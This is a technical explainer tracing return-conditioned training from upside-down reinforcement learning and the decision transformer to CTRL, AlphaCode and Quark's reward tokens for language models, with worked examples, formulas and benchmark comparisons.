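# From Return-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Reward Scores in Language Model Prompts

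## What does it mean to train a model to hit a requested reward?

Return-conditioned training teaches a machine-learning model to act or write by imitation. Each recorded behaviour is labelled with the reward it earned, and the model learns to reproduce the behaviour given the situation and the label. After training, the user sets the label, usually to a high number, and the model produces the kind of behaviour that had high numbers in its training data. The idea developed in reinforcement learning, with upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the decision transformer (2021). Researchers later applied it to language models, where the label eventually became a list of reward scores in the prompt.

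### Policies, episodes and returns

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards, which are numbers that grade its actions, so nobody has to supply the right answer. Take a small robot that carries parcels through an office building. At each step, the robot registers its position (the *state*) and moves in some direction (the *action*). Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state, written π(a|s). One trip is an *episode*, which ends when the parcel arrives or the battery runs out. The engineers set the *reward*, for example −1 for every step and +20 on delivery. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A delivery in 8 steps has a return of 12, a delivery in 15 steps has a return of 5, and a trip where the battery runs out after 30 steps without a delivery has a return of −30.

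Now suppose the engineers have a year of old logs. On some trips a person steered the robot by remote control, and on others a crude program turned it at random. The mixture of the two, treated as a single probability distribution over actions, is called the *behaviour policy*, π₀. The term applies to whatever produced the data, good or bad.

Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for using rewards even though supervised learning works so well: a reward only has to be measurable. Engineers can time a program without having a formula for its speed or knowing what the fastest version would look like. Supervised learning, by contrast, needs the correct output for each input and a loss function with a usable slope.

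The same terms apply to a language model, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. The reward and the return are therefore the same number, and "score" can refer to either.

### Two uses for a reward

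Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to increase expected reward. Value-learning methods train a network to predict the return from each action, and the policy then takes the action with the highest prediction. Policy gradient methods skip the prediction and instead sample actions from the current policy, raising the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Since probabilities must sum to one, the probabilities of other actions fall. For language models, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that each update moves the parameters in a direction that makes the sampled response more likely, weighted by the reward.

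For most of what people want from a chatbot, there is no stopwatch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score responses from human judgements. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. A policy gradient algorithm then trained the language model to maximise the average of

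r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and π₀ the language model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It charges the new model for drifting away from the old one, at a price β.

The penalty changes what the best possible policy looks like. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the optimum is a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is

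π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

where Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Return-conditioned training gives the model the reward as an input instead of training it to maximise reward. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes this as swapping the roles of actions and returns. A value function takes an action and predicts a return, while the paper's "behaviour function" takes a desired return and gives a probability for each action. The training loss is the usual imitation loss, −log π(a|s, g), summed over the data, with the return g as an extra input alongside the state s.

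### Four answers about the sky

Suppose a language model writes four responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", and a rater scores each from 1 to 5. Return-conditioned training turns the scored responses into four training pairs.

| Input to the model | Text to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? Score: 1 | (A) It reflects the sea. |
| Why is the sky blue? Score: 2 | (B) That is just the colour of air. |
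| Why is the sky blue? Score: 4 | (C) Air scatters blue light more than red. |
| Why is the sky blue? Score: 5 | (D) Sunlight mixes all colours. Air scatters the blue part most, so blue reaches the eye from every side. |

The answer was labelled with its score of 1 only after it was written, as though someone had requested that score and the model had delivered it. This is called *hindsight labelling*, and Srivastava and colleagues trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993 and to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for robots and other agents. In the parcel robot's logs, the wandering 15-step route becomes a perfect demonstration of how to earn a return of 5.

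The relabelled example is true, even though relabelling may look like cheating. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives the reason for the closely related case of goals, which is that the commanded goal does not affect how the environment responds to an action. The corridors are the same length whatever the robot's instructions were. Likewise, the rater scored the text about the sea and would have given it a 1 under any request.

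At test time, the user writes a prompt followed by "Score: 5". The model could answer the sky question from memory. For a new prompt ("Why do leaves turn red?"), it must have learned from many prompts how responses scored 5 differ from responses scored 2. Low-scoring examples help it learn this, which is why return-conditioned training keeps them. *Filtering*, a simpler alternative, would discard A and B and train the model to imitate the remaining responses without score labels.

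Data of roughly this shape exist in bulk. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions, had four models respond to each one, and used GPT-4 to score the responses from 1 to 5. (They gave four such scores per response, one for each of four qualities.)

### What perfect training learns

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the imitation loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In the simplest case this is a matter of counting, as Srivastava and colleagues show: of all the recorded runs that started in state s and earned return g, what fraction began with action a? That fraction is P(a|s, g). By the definition of conditional probability,

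P(a|s, g) = P(a, g|s) / P(g|s)

and the numerator splits into P(a|s), which is simply the behaviour policy, times P(g|s, a), the chance that the action leads to that return. So the conditioned policy is

π(a|s, g) = π₀(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s).

This is Bayes' rule, with the behaviour policy as the prior and the requested return as the evidence. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues describe the same result when they write that the learned policy "re-weights the behavior" (*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, 2022).

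A more realistic version of the sky example has more data and raters who are not perfectly consistent, so the same answer sometimes gets a 5 and sometimes does not. The model that generated the data produces answer A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%.

| Answer | Share in the data | Chance of a 5 | Product | Share when the request is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 0.015 | 8.6% |
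| C | 20% | 40% | 0.080 | 45.7% |
| D | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 45.7% |

The products sum to 0.175. This sum is P(g|s), the probability of a 5 for this prompt in the data, and is called the *return coverage*. Dividing each product by 0.175 gives the last column.

Requesting a 5 eliminates answer A and raises the chance of earning a 5 from 17.5% to about 55%. But the policy still gives C as often as D, even though D is twice as likely to earn a 5, because C was twice as common to begin with. A policy that always gave D would earn a 5 in 80% of cases. Conditioning on a high return is therefore different from maximising the return, and requesting a 5 doesn't guarantee getting one.

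Now imagine a fifth answer, E, so good that every rater would give it a 5, which the behaviour policy never wrote. Its share in the data is zero, and zero times anything is zero. An answer that is merely rare fares little better. P(g|s, a) can't exceed 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/P(g|s), which is 5.7 in this example. Something the behaviour policy wrote once in a thousand tries would come up at most about six times in a thousand. (Real networks never assign exactly zero to a text, and they generalise between examples, so a trained model may stray from the formula. Srivastava and colleagues hope for just that: an agent that has hit a ball a few times should work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit. The formula, though, offers no promise of it.)

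Scoring with a reward model removes the inconsistency, because the same response to the same prompt always gets the same score. P(g|s, a) is therefore either 0 or 1, and the conditioned policy is the behaviour policy restricted to responses with exactly the requested score, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example designed to show how little reweighting can achieve. One action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the policy's success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the available gain, although enough data would make it easy to see which action is better. When exact conditioning on success fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy, and Russo proves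 that it never makes the policy worse.

In the KL-penalised optimum, too, each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor, so an answer that started at zero stays at zero. But here an engineer can strengthen the factor's effect by lowering β, as far as the reward model can be trusted. If each sky answer's reward is its chance of a 5, the KL formula gives D a share of 71% with β = 0.2 and 96% with β = 0.1. In return-conditioned training, the data fix the size of the factor, and the engineer can change only the request.

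The two routes are still more similar than they look. For pass-or-fail rewards, Russo shows that the first gradient step of imitating successes points in exactly the same direction as a policy gradient step. After that, the policy gradient method draws fresh samples from the updated policy, while the imitation method keeps training on the old ones.

### Several scores at once

People usually want a response to meet more than one objective. A *reward vector* lists a response's scores, one for each objective. UltraFeedback scores responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so a response might have the vector (5, 4, 4, 2).

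*Preference weights* are numbers that represent how much a user cares about each objective. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) uses the common definition, in which the weights are never negative and sum to one. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results turns the vector of scores into a single number, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise.

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose the achievable scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (5, 2), (4, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3). The first three are on the front, but (3, 3) is not, because (4, 4) scores higher on both objectives.

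Target scores and preference weights can look similar in a prompt, but they mean different things. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a model on prompts that open with weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Weights set how much each objective counts relative to the other, and more of either is always better. The numbers in a prompt that reads "harmless 4.5, helpful 2.0" are targets, which are specific scores on the reward model's scale. A response that scored 4 for helpfulness would miss its target, even if the user was pleased with it. It can also be impossible to meet both targets at once, a problem that doesn't arise with weights.

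A user's weights must be converted into target scores before a return-conditioned model can use them. The obvious method is to map each weight linearly onto the range of its score, but according to *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), this typically falls short of the Pareto front. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a user who weights two objectives equally (0.5 and 0.5) would request 3 and 3, even if the model could reach 4 and 4. The paper uses a different rule. Some work deliberately blurs the distinction between weights and targets. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a model so that its reward vector comes out close to the "preference vector" in the prompt, which effectively makes those preferences targets.

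The original method was developed for agents in simulated worlds. It has known weaknesses: it selects for luck, depends on rewards that already occur in the data, and can't combine the good parts of different attempts. How much of the method, and which of these weaknesses, carried over to chatbots, where the actions are text and the returns are scores?

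## How did upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer work?

A request for a high return doesn't specify how long the agent (the model that acts) may take to earn it. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, added a time limit, so the agent receives commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

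### Commands with a time limit

The time limit can change which action is right. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny world where the agent first chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of -1. To collect exactly 1 in one step, the agent should take the first action, but to do so in two steps, it should take the second.

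The training examples come from stretches of recorded behaviour, each of which demonstrates how to obey some command. Suppose the parcel robot's logs contain a delivery in three steps, with rewards of −1, −1 and +19 (the last step costs 1 and earns 20). The first two steps show how to collect −2 in 2 steps, and the whole log shows how to collect 17 in 3. This log contains six such stretches, and the number grows roughly with the square of the log's length. Schmidhuber estimates that a recording of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

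For each stretch, the network receives the starting state along with the return and length of the stretch, and it learns to output the first action. The loss is the usual imitation loss with one more input:

−log π(a | s, dʳ, dʰ)

where dʳ is the desired return and dʰ is the desired *horizon*, the number of steps allowed. Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that run to the end of an episode, which leaves three in the robot's log. This throws away most of the possible examples, but the commands they cared about at test time also ran to the end.

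Schmidhuber described a command for "more than" a given reward as well. To train it, the engineer switches on an extra input and writes in half of what the stretch earned, or three quarters, or seven eighths. The label is still true, since a stretch that earned 16 did earn more than 8. (The proposal also allowed for rewards that are lists of numbers, and for environments with chance in them.)

### The training loop

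Srivastava and colleagues wanted agents that earn high returns, but the imitation loss does not favour high returns over low ones. They therefore steered the agent towards high returns through their choice of data and commands. With their settings for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Play 50 episodes with random actions and put them in the *replay buffer*, a store of past episodes.
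2. Train the network on examples from the buffer for 150 updates.
3. Pick out the 100 episodes in the buffer with the highest returns. Their average length becomes the next desired horizon. Draw the next desired returns evenly from the range between their mean return and one standard deviation above it.
4. Play 20 new episodes under these commands, sampling each action from the network's probabilities, and add them to the buffer, which keeps only the best 600.
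5. Go back to step 2.

If the best episodes averaged a return of 150, with a standard deviation of 20, the next requests would be for returns between 150 and 170. Some of the new episodes beat the old ones, either through lucky sampling or because the network generalises to the slightly higher request. These replace the worst episodes in the buffer, so the requests rise.

The loop matters because, under the Bayes formula for perfect training, an action that never occurs in the data gets zero probability, however high the requested return. With the loop, the data improve from round to round. But the network then trains on poor episodes only early on, so the finished agent may not reliably produce a low return when given that command.

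### The countdown

After every step of an episode, the program updates the command by subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and one from the horizon. Suppose the parcel robot is three steps from its destination and receives the command "17 in 3 steps".

| Step | Desired return | Steps left | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | +19 |
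| End | 0 | 0 | |

The desired return goes up at first, because subtracting a reward of −1 adds 1. The commands in the table match the labels from the recorded delivery (17 in 3, 18 in 2, 19 in 1), so at every step the network receives a state and command that appeared together in its training data.

If a trolley blocks the corridor and the robot waits for all three steps, the countdown reaches a return of 20 in 0 steps. That is impossible from any state, since even a robot next to its destination can earn only 19. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, where penalties can make the desired return too high to achieve. During evaluation, they capped the desired return at an estimate of the highest achievable return and kept the horizon at 1 or more.

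### What the first agents achieved

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down reinforcement learning with standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, running each method 20 times per task.

On LunarLander, every method passed an average return of 200, the threshold for solving the task. The upside-down agents did about as well as DQN, a value-learning method, and both were behind A2C, which combines a policy gradient with a learned value function. In TakeCover, where the agent dodges fireballs in a room from the game Doom, the upside-down agents comfortably beat both DQN and A2C. They also beat two policy gradient methods, TRPO and PPO, at making a three-link robot swim. They did worse at balancing a double pendulum. Most runs eventually reached the maximum return of about 9,300, but far more slowly than the other algorithms, and some never reached it.

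The method looked better when the researchers withheld all rewards until the last step of the episode. The standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance. This makes sense because each label sums the rewards over the rest of the episode, and delaying a reward to the end doesn't remove it from the sum.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether agents followed the requested return or had just learned one good policy. For one trained LunarLander agent, they varied the initial request and averaged the obtained return over 100 episodes for each request. Requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98. But an agent trained on the delayed-reward version earned over 200 for most requests and did worse only when the request was very low. Another agent, trained the same way but with a different random seed, followed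 requests more closely. In TakeCover, higher requests mainly made the results more variable, without raising the average.

A network can ignore the command and still achieve a low loss, especially early in training, when the recorded episodes are much alike. Srivastava and colleagues found that feeding in the command alongside the state gave very inconsistent results. They got more reliable agents by using multiplication to combine the two. In one version, the command produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature that the network computes from the state, and the network multiplies the feature by that number, so changing the command affects all the later computation.

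### A parallel invention

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, published much the same idea in the same month. Their simpler version conditions on the return and has no horizon. Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, describe how removing the horizon from an upside-down command gives a reward-conditioned policy, and removing the return as well gives *behaviour cloning*, which imitates everything in the data.

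Kumar and colleagues came to the idea from the KL-limited objective, and their derivation shows how the request can do the work of the KL penalty's price β. In the KL-penalised optimum, behaviours with the same return Z all get the same factor, exp(Z/β), so the problem splits into two parts. The policy imitates past behaviour given its return, with no reweighting at all, and the engineer draws the requests from

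p*(Z) ∝ p₀(Z) · exp(Z/β)

where p₀(Z) is how often the return Z occurred in the data. When the return involves no chance, a perfectly trained policy that receives requests in these proportions reproduces the KL-penalised optimum. In practice, Kumar and colleagues approximated p* with a normal distribution that moves up as better returns come in.

Their second version conditions on the *advantage* of an action, which is the return that followed it minus a learned prediction of the return from that state. This brings back the value function that Schmidhuber wanted to avoid, but it worked much better, and the return version was behind on every task. The advantage version reached 238 on LunarLander, and across the benchmark tasks it outperformed TRPO and did about as well as PPO or better. When Kumar and colleagues trained the return version on a fixed dataset from a mediocre policy, it did about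 as well as behaviour cloning, so the return label added little.

One possible reason is that the return version has no countdown. It draws one target and holds it fixed for the whole episode. In the parcel example, the training labels would be 17, 18 and 19, but the test-time inputs would be 17, 17 and 17. Srivastava and colleagues pointed out this mismatch, which gets worse as an episode gets longer.

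Kumar and colleagues judged that both versions achieved values similar enough to their targets. But *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that with plain advantage conditioning, the advantages of the chosen actions vary widely and often fall below the requested value.

### The decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the loop of collecting new episodes. It used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It treated each recording as a kind of text and used the same type of network as GPT models to continue it.

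A recorded episode becomes the sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

where R̂ₜ is the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come from step t onwards. The three-step delivery would read: 17, first position, first move, 18, second position, second move, 19, third position, third move. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go in place of the rewards themselves because the action should depend on the reward the user wants in future, and past rewards don't express that.

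The model turns returns, states and actions into vectors of the same size, using a separate linear layer for each (images first go through a convolutional network). It then adds a learned vector for the time step, which is the same for a step's return, state and action. Attention layers process the last K steps, or 3K items. At each position, these layers combine information from earlier positions, weighted by learned relevance, while a mask blocks later ones. The model predicts the action aₜ from its output at the state sₜ, which draws on the return-to-go and the state but not aₜ.

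The loss is the imitation loss for discrete actions, such as joystick moves, and squared error for continuous ones, such as motor forces. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this didn't improve performance.

At test time, the user supplies the first state and a high target return, and the model outputs an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the target and adds the action, the new state and the new target to the sequence. The target counts down as in upside-down reinforcement learning, but there is no explicit horizon. A chatbot response that gets a single score at the end would not need this countdown, because there is nothing to subtract until the response is complete.

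Removing the history and giving the model only the current step (K = 1) lowered its score from 106.1 to 2.5 on the Atari game Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the recordings come from many different policies, the history helps the model identify which policy produced the actions.

### Results on Atari and D4RL

For the Atari tests, Chen and colleagues used 1% of the experience that a DQN agent collected during training, which came to 500,000 steps per game. They compared their model mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-learning method for offline data that deliberately keeps its estimates pessimistic. In the scores below, 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. The ± figures give the spread over three training runs.

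| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Chen and colleagues call the decision transformer competitive with CQL on three of the four games. On Qbert, it scored about a seventh of CQL's score and slightly less than behaviour cloning. The Breakout result is the most impressive but also very noisy.

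The second set of tests used three simulated walking and running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. The "medium" data come from a single policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" data contain everything an agent recorded while training to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" data are an equal mix of medium and expert behaviour. The table averages the paper's scores over the three robots, with 100 representing expert performance.

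| Dataset | Decision transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |
| All nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

Adding a fourth task, in which an arm reaches for a target, lowers the overall averages to 69.2, 54.2 and 46.4. (The paper's own table swaps the two averages for behaviour cloning.)

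In the comparison with behaviour cloning, the return label made no difference on average on the medium data, which come from one policy of fairly even quality. It helped a lot on the two mixed datasets, where plain imitation copies bad behaviour along with good.

The decision transformer's lead over CQL is less certain. Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) later ran CQL themselves for *RvS*, using a corrected release of the datasets. In their runs, CQL averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets, ahead of the decision transformer's 74.7.

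Chen and colleagues also ran tests that suit the method better. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the third, where it gets a reward only if it took the key. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%, so the benefit came from knowing how each episode ended and not from the transformer.

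Moving all of Hopper's rewards to the last step cut CQL's score on the medium-expert data from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's score barely changed (107.6 to 107.3).

In one small experiment, the model generated its own target return. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. The model predicted how likely each return was, and the researchers multiplied this prediction by a term that strongly favoured short paths. The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. Of these paths, 15.8% were not in the training data and joined pieces of different walks, a first, modest case of *stitching*. In the main experiments, the researchers set the target by hand.

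The decision transformer's target return for the robots was usually near expert performance, but half the expert return worked better for HalfCheetah. Obtained returns rose with requested returns on every task plotted in the paper, and almost matched them on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker.

### Which design choices mattered

To test how much the transformer contributes to return conditioning, Emmons and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and takes only the current state and the desired outcome as input. They defined the outcome as the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. On the robot datasets, now including recordings of random behaviour, this network averaged 54.7 and the decision transformer 57.0. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the simple network scored higher, at 25.6 against 19.8.

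Emmons and colleagues also fed the network the desired outcome alongside the state, an approach that had given Srivastava and colleagues trouble. Network size probably explains the different results. Larger networks generally did better in Emmons and colleagues' tests. They argue that this is to be expected because the network must represent a range of policies, from bad to good, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs only one.

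Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small dataset of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but hurt on some other datasets. The imitation loss on held-out data predicted poorly which settings would work best. In the kitchen tasks, settings with almost identical losses produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. An engineer with only a fixed dataset therefore has no dependable way to choose between settings.

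The choice of what to condition on mattered even more. Emmons and colleagues compared conditioning on desired rewards with conditioning on desired goals, such as a location in the maze or a kitchen with all the tasks done.

| Tasks | Conditioned on reward | Conditioned on goal | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 53.5 | 16.7 |
| Kitchen | 1.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |

Emmons and colleagues speculate that a goal's spatial information helps the network generalise. A reward of 1 indicates only that the trip should succeed, not where to go. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because goal conditioning assumes that the engineer knows how the reward is defined. In the kitchen tasks, plain imitation does nearly as well as goal conditioning, so the more striking result is how badly reward conditioning does.

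Emmons and colleagues also found a case where the return jumped between two levels as the request increased, instead of rising gradually. They trained the reward-conditioned network on Walker's medium-expert data, which contain two levels of skill and little in between. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. No request produced a return between the two levels. They therefore had to tune the target for each task by testing it in the environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid.

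### Taking the return out of the sequence

A third of the items in the decision transformer's sequence are returns-to-go, each a single number. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes these items and blends the return into the representation of the state, either before or after the transformer processes the sequence. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so going from three items per step to two reduces it to 4/9 of the original, not counting the computation for blending.

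The slimmer model averaged 82.6 on the nine robot datasets, compared with 74.7 for the original decision transformer. Nearly half of the gain comes from one dataset, Hopper-medium. The new design may not explain all of the improvement, because Wang and colleagues requested a return of 7,200 for Hopper, twice the 3,600 that Chen and colleagues had requested. On Adroit, a harder set of tasks with a simulated hand, Wang and colleagues report 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the decision transformer. The 53.1 uses the best variant of their model for each task, and the best single variant averages 48.3.

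The variants differ in how much of the return-to-go series they use. For the walking robots, adjusting each state using the return-to-go at that step was enough. This failed on Adroit, where the best results came from an attention layer that compares the states with the whole series. Wang and colleagues explain that the series provides information about past rewards as well as a target, because the drop from one return-to-go to the next equals the reward just received. A sudden drop can reveal an event that the state doesn't show.

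## How did Quark turn the requested reward into a token for language models?

The decision transformer receives its target return as a number, which a linear layer turns into a vector. An ordinary language model has no such layer. It takes a sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each one. To pass it a reward, an engineer can add tokens to the vocabulary that stand for rewards. Before anyone did this, researchers used labels at the start of a text to state other facts about it.

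### Labels for source, style and correctness

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Every stretch of training text began with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. The loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, with the code c as an extra input:

−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

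This is the same imitation loss as in return-conditioned training, except that the model is conditioned on the text's source instead of a return. Given the opening words "A knife", the model writes about a stabbing under the Horror code and about a satisfied customer under the Reviews code. Web addresses also work as codes. Given an invented news address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model writes about Bush and Blair if the address contains the year 2007, and about Trump and May if it contains 2018.

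After the code "Reviews", the user can add "Rating: 5.0" to get praise or "Rating: 1.0" to get a complaint. The rating is the customer's score for the product rather than a reward for the quality of the text, so even an eloquent complaint about a phone case belongs under 1.0. Keskar and colleagues warn that the model learns which statements go with which sources, not whether those statements are good or bad, true or false.

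*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes a test of a label closer to a reward. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic marker before their prompts. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmless prompts, the average of these scores fell only from 0.51 to 0.49, whereas filtering the toxic documents out of the training data lowered it to 0.37. The marker may have had so little effect because most of the training text was non-toxic. Only about 2% of documents in the source corpus were toxic, so if the training sample was typical, the non-toxic marker applied to about 98% of it. By the Bayes formula, adding that marker to a perfectly trained model's prompt can't raise any text's probability by more than about 2%.

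Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, labeled programs as correct or incorrect, which is return-conditioned training with two possible returns. Their system writes programs for coding competitions. It learned from programs that people had submitted, many of them wrong (only 27% of the C++ programs in the training set were correct). In training, Li and colleagues added a line above each problem description to state whether the program that followed was correct. When they used the model, that line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION".

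Li and colleagues added the label at the same time as a second training task, in which the model predicts whether a program is correct, so their results don't show how much each contributed. With 1,000 sampled programs per problem and ten submissions allowed, the two together raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%. With a million samples the gain was much smaller, from 22.4% to 23.2%, perhaps because a sample that large often contains a correct program anyway.

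### The Quark algorithm

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, was designed to remove faults such as toxic or repetitive writing from a trained language model's output. Programs could already score a finished text for these faults, but such a score doesn't show which words to change.

1. Sample a response to every training prompt from the original model, score the responses and store them in a *data pool*.
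2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into K bands of equal size, called quantiles. Each band has its own *reward token*, from r₁ for the lowest to r_K for the highest.
3. Train the model to reproduce the responses, given the prompt with the right reward token in front.
4. Put r_K in front of every training prompt, sample new responses, score them and add them to the pool. Go back to step 2.

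The K reward tokens are new vocabulary items, and the model learns a vector for each during training. At test time, the user's prompt always starts with r_K.

Lu and colleagues credit CTRL's control codes for Quark's learned vectors and reinforcement learning with human feedback for its KL penalty. They credit the decision transformer for the idea of putting the desired reward in the input, before the behaviour that is supposed to earn it.

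Lu and colleagues also say that, unlike the decision transformer, Quark collects new samples in step 4, which they call exploration, and treats a whole response as one decision with one reward, so it doesn't need to count down the remaining reward. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which they don't cite, had a similar loop, but its buffer kept only the best episodes, while Quark's pool also keeps the bad responses.

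### One round with five bands

Suppose K = 5 and the pool holds ten responses, scored from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic). Each band gets two. After some training, the model writes five new responses when given the token r₅. Quark adds them to the pool and sorts all fifteen again. The new responses are in bold.

| Token | First sort | Second sort |
|---|---|---|
| r₅ | 0.98, 0.95 | **0.99**, 0.98, **0.97** |
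| r₄ | 0.91, 0.88 | **0.96**, 0.95, **0.93** |
| r₃ | 0.80, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.80 |
| r₂ | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.72, **0.70**, 0.61 |
| r₁ | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.08 |

The response that scored 0.95 has moved from the top band to the second, although its text and score haven't changed. A reward token gives a response's rank in the current pool, so its meaning shifts as the pool improves. Through hindsight labelling, the new response that scored 0.70 becomes an example of r₂, although the model wrote it when asked for r₅.

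Ranks remove the trial and error that Emmons and colleagues needed to find a target return for each task. With Quark, the best available request is always r_K, and the pool always contains examples of it. In exchange, the user can no longer ask for a particular score, and the top band of a bad pool may still be bad. (Since Quark sorts the responses to all prompts together, a prompt that usually draws rude replies may also have none in the top band.)

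In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the model for 8,000 updates of 128 examples each, with 16 rounds of exploration, one every 500 updates.

### The objective

In step 3, the program picks a band k at random, with equal chances for all K bands, and then picks a prompt x and response y from that band. Training maximises the average of

log π(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k) )

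where π₀ is the original model, π the new one and y₍<t₎ the part of the response before token t. The first term is the imitation loss with its sign flipped. The second is a KL penalty, computed at every position in the response. At one position it equals

Σᵥ π₀(v) · log[ π₀(v) / π(v) ]

summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "You are" and the original model's options for the next word are "great" (50%), "late" (30%) and "stupid" (20%). Given r₅, the new model assigns them 60%, 38% and 2%. The sum is then about 0.30, mainly because "stupid" has become ten times less likely. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for toxicity, so the penalty is 0.015. If the training example continues with "great", the imitation term improves by log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, so the penalty offsets only a small part of the improvement.

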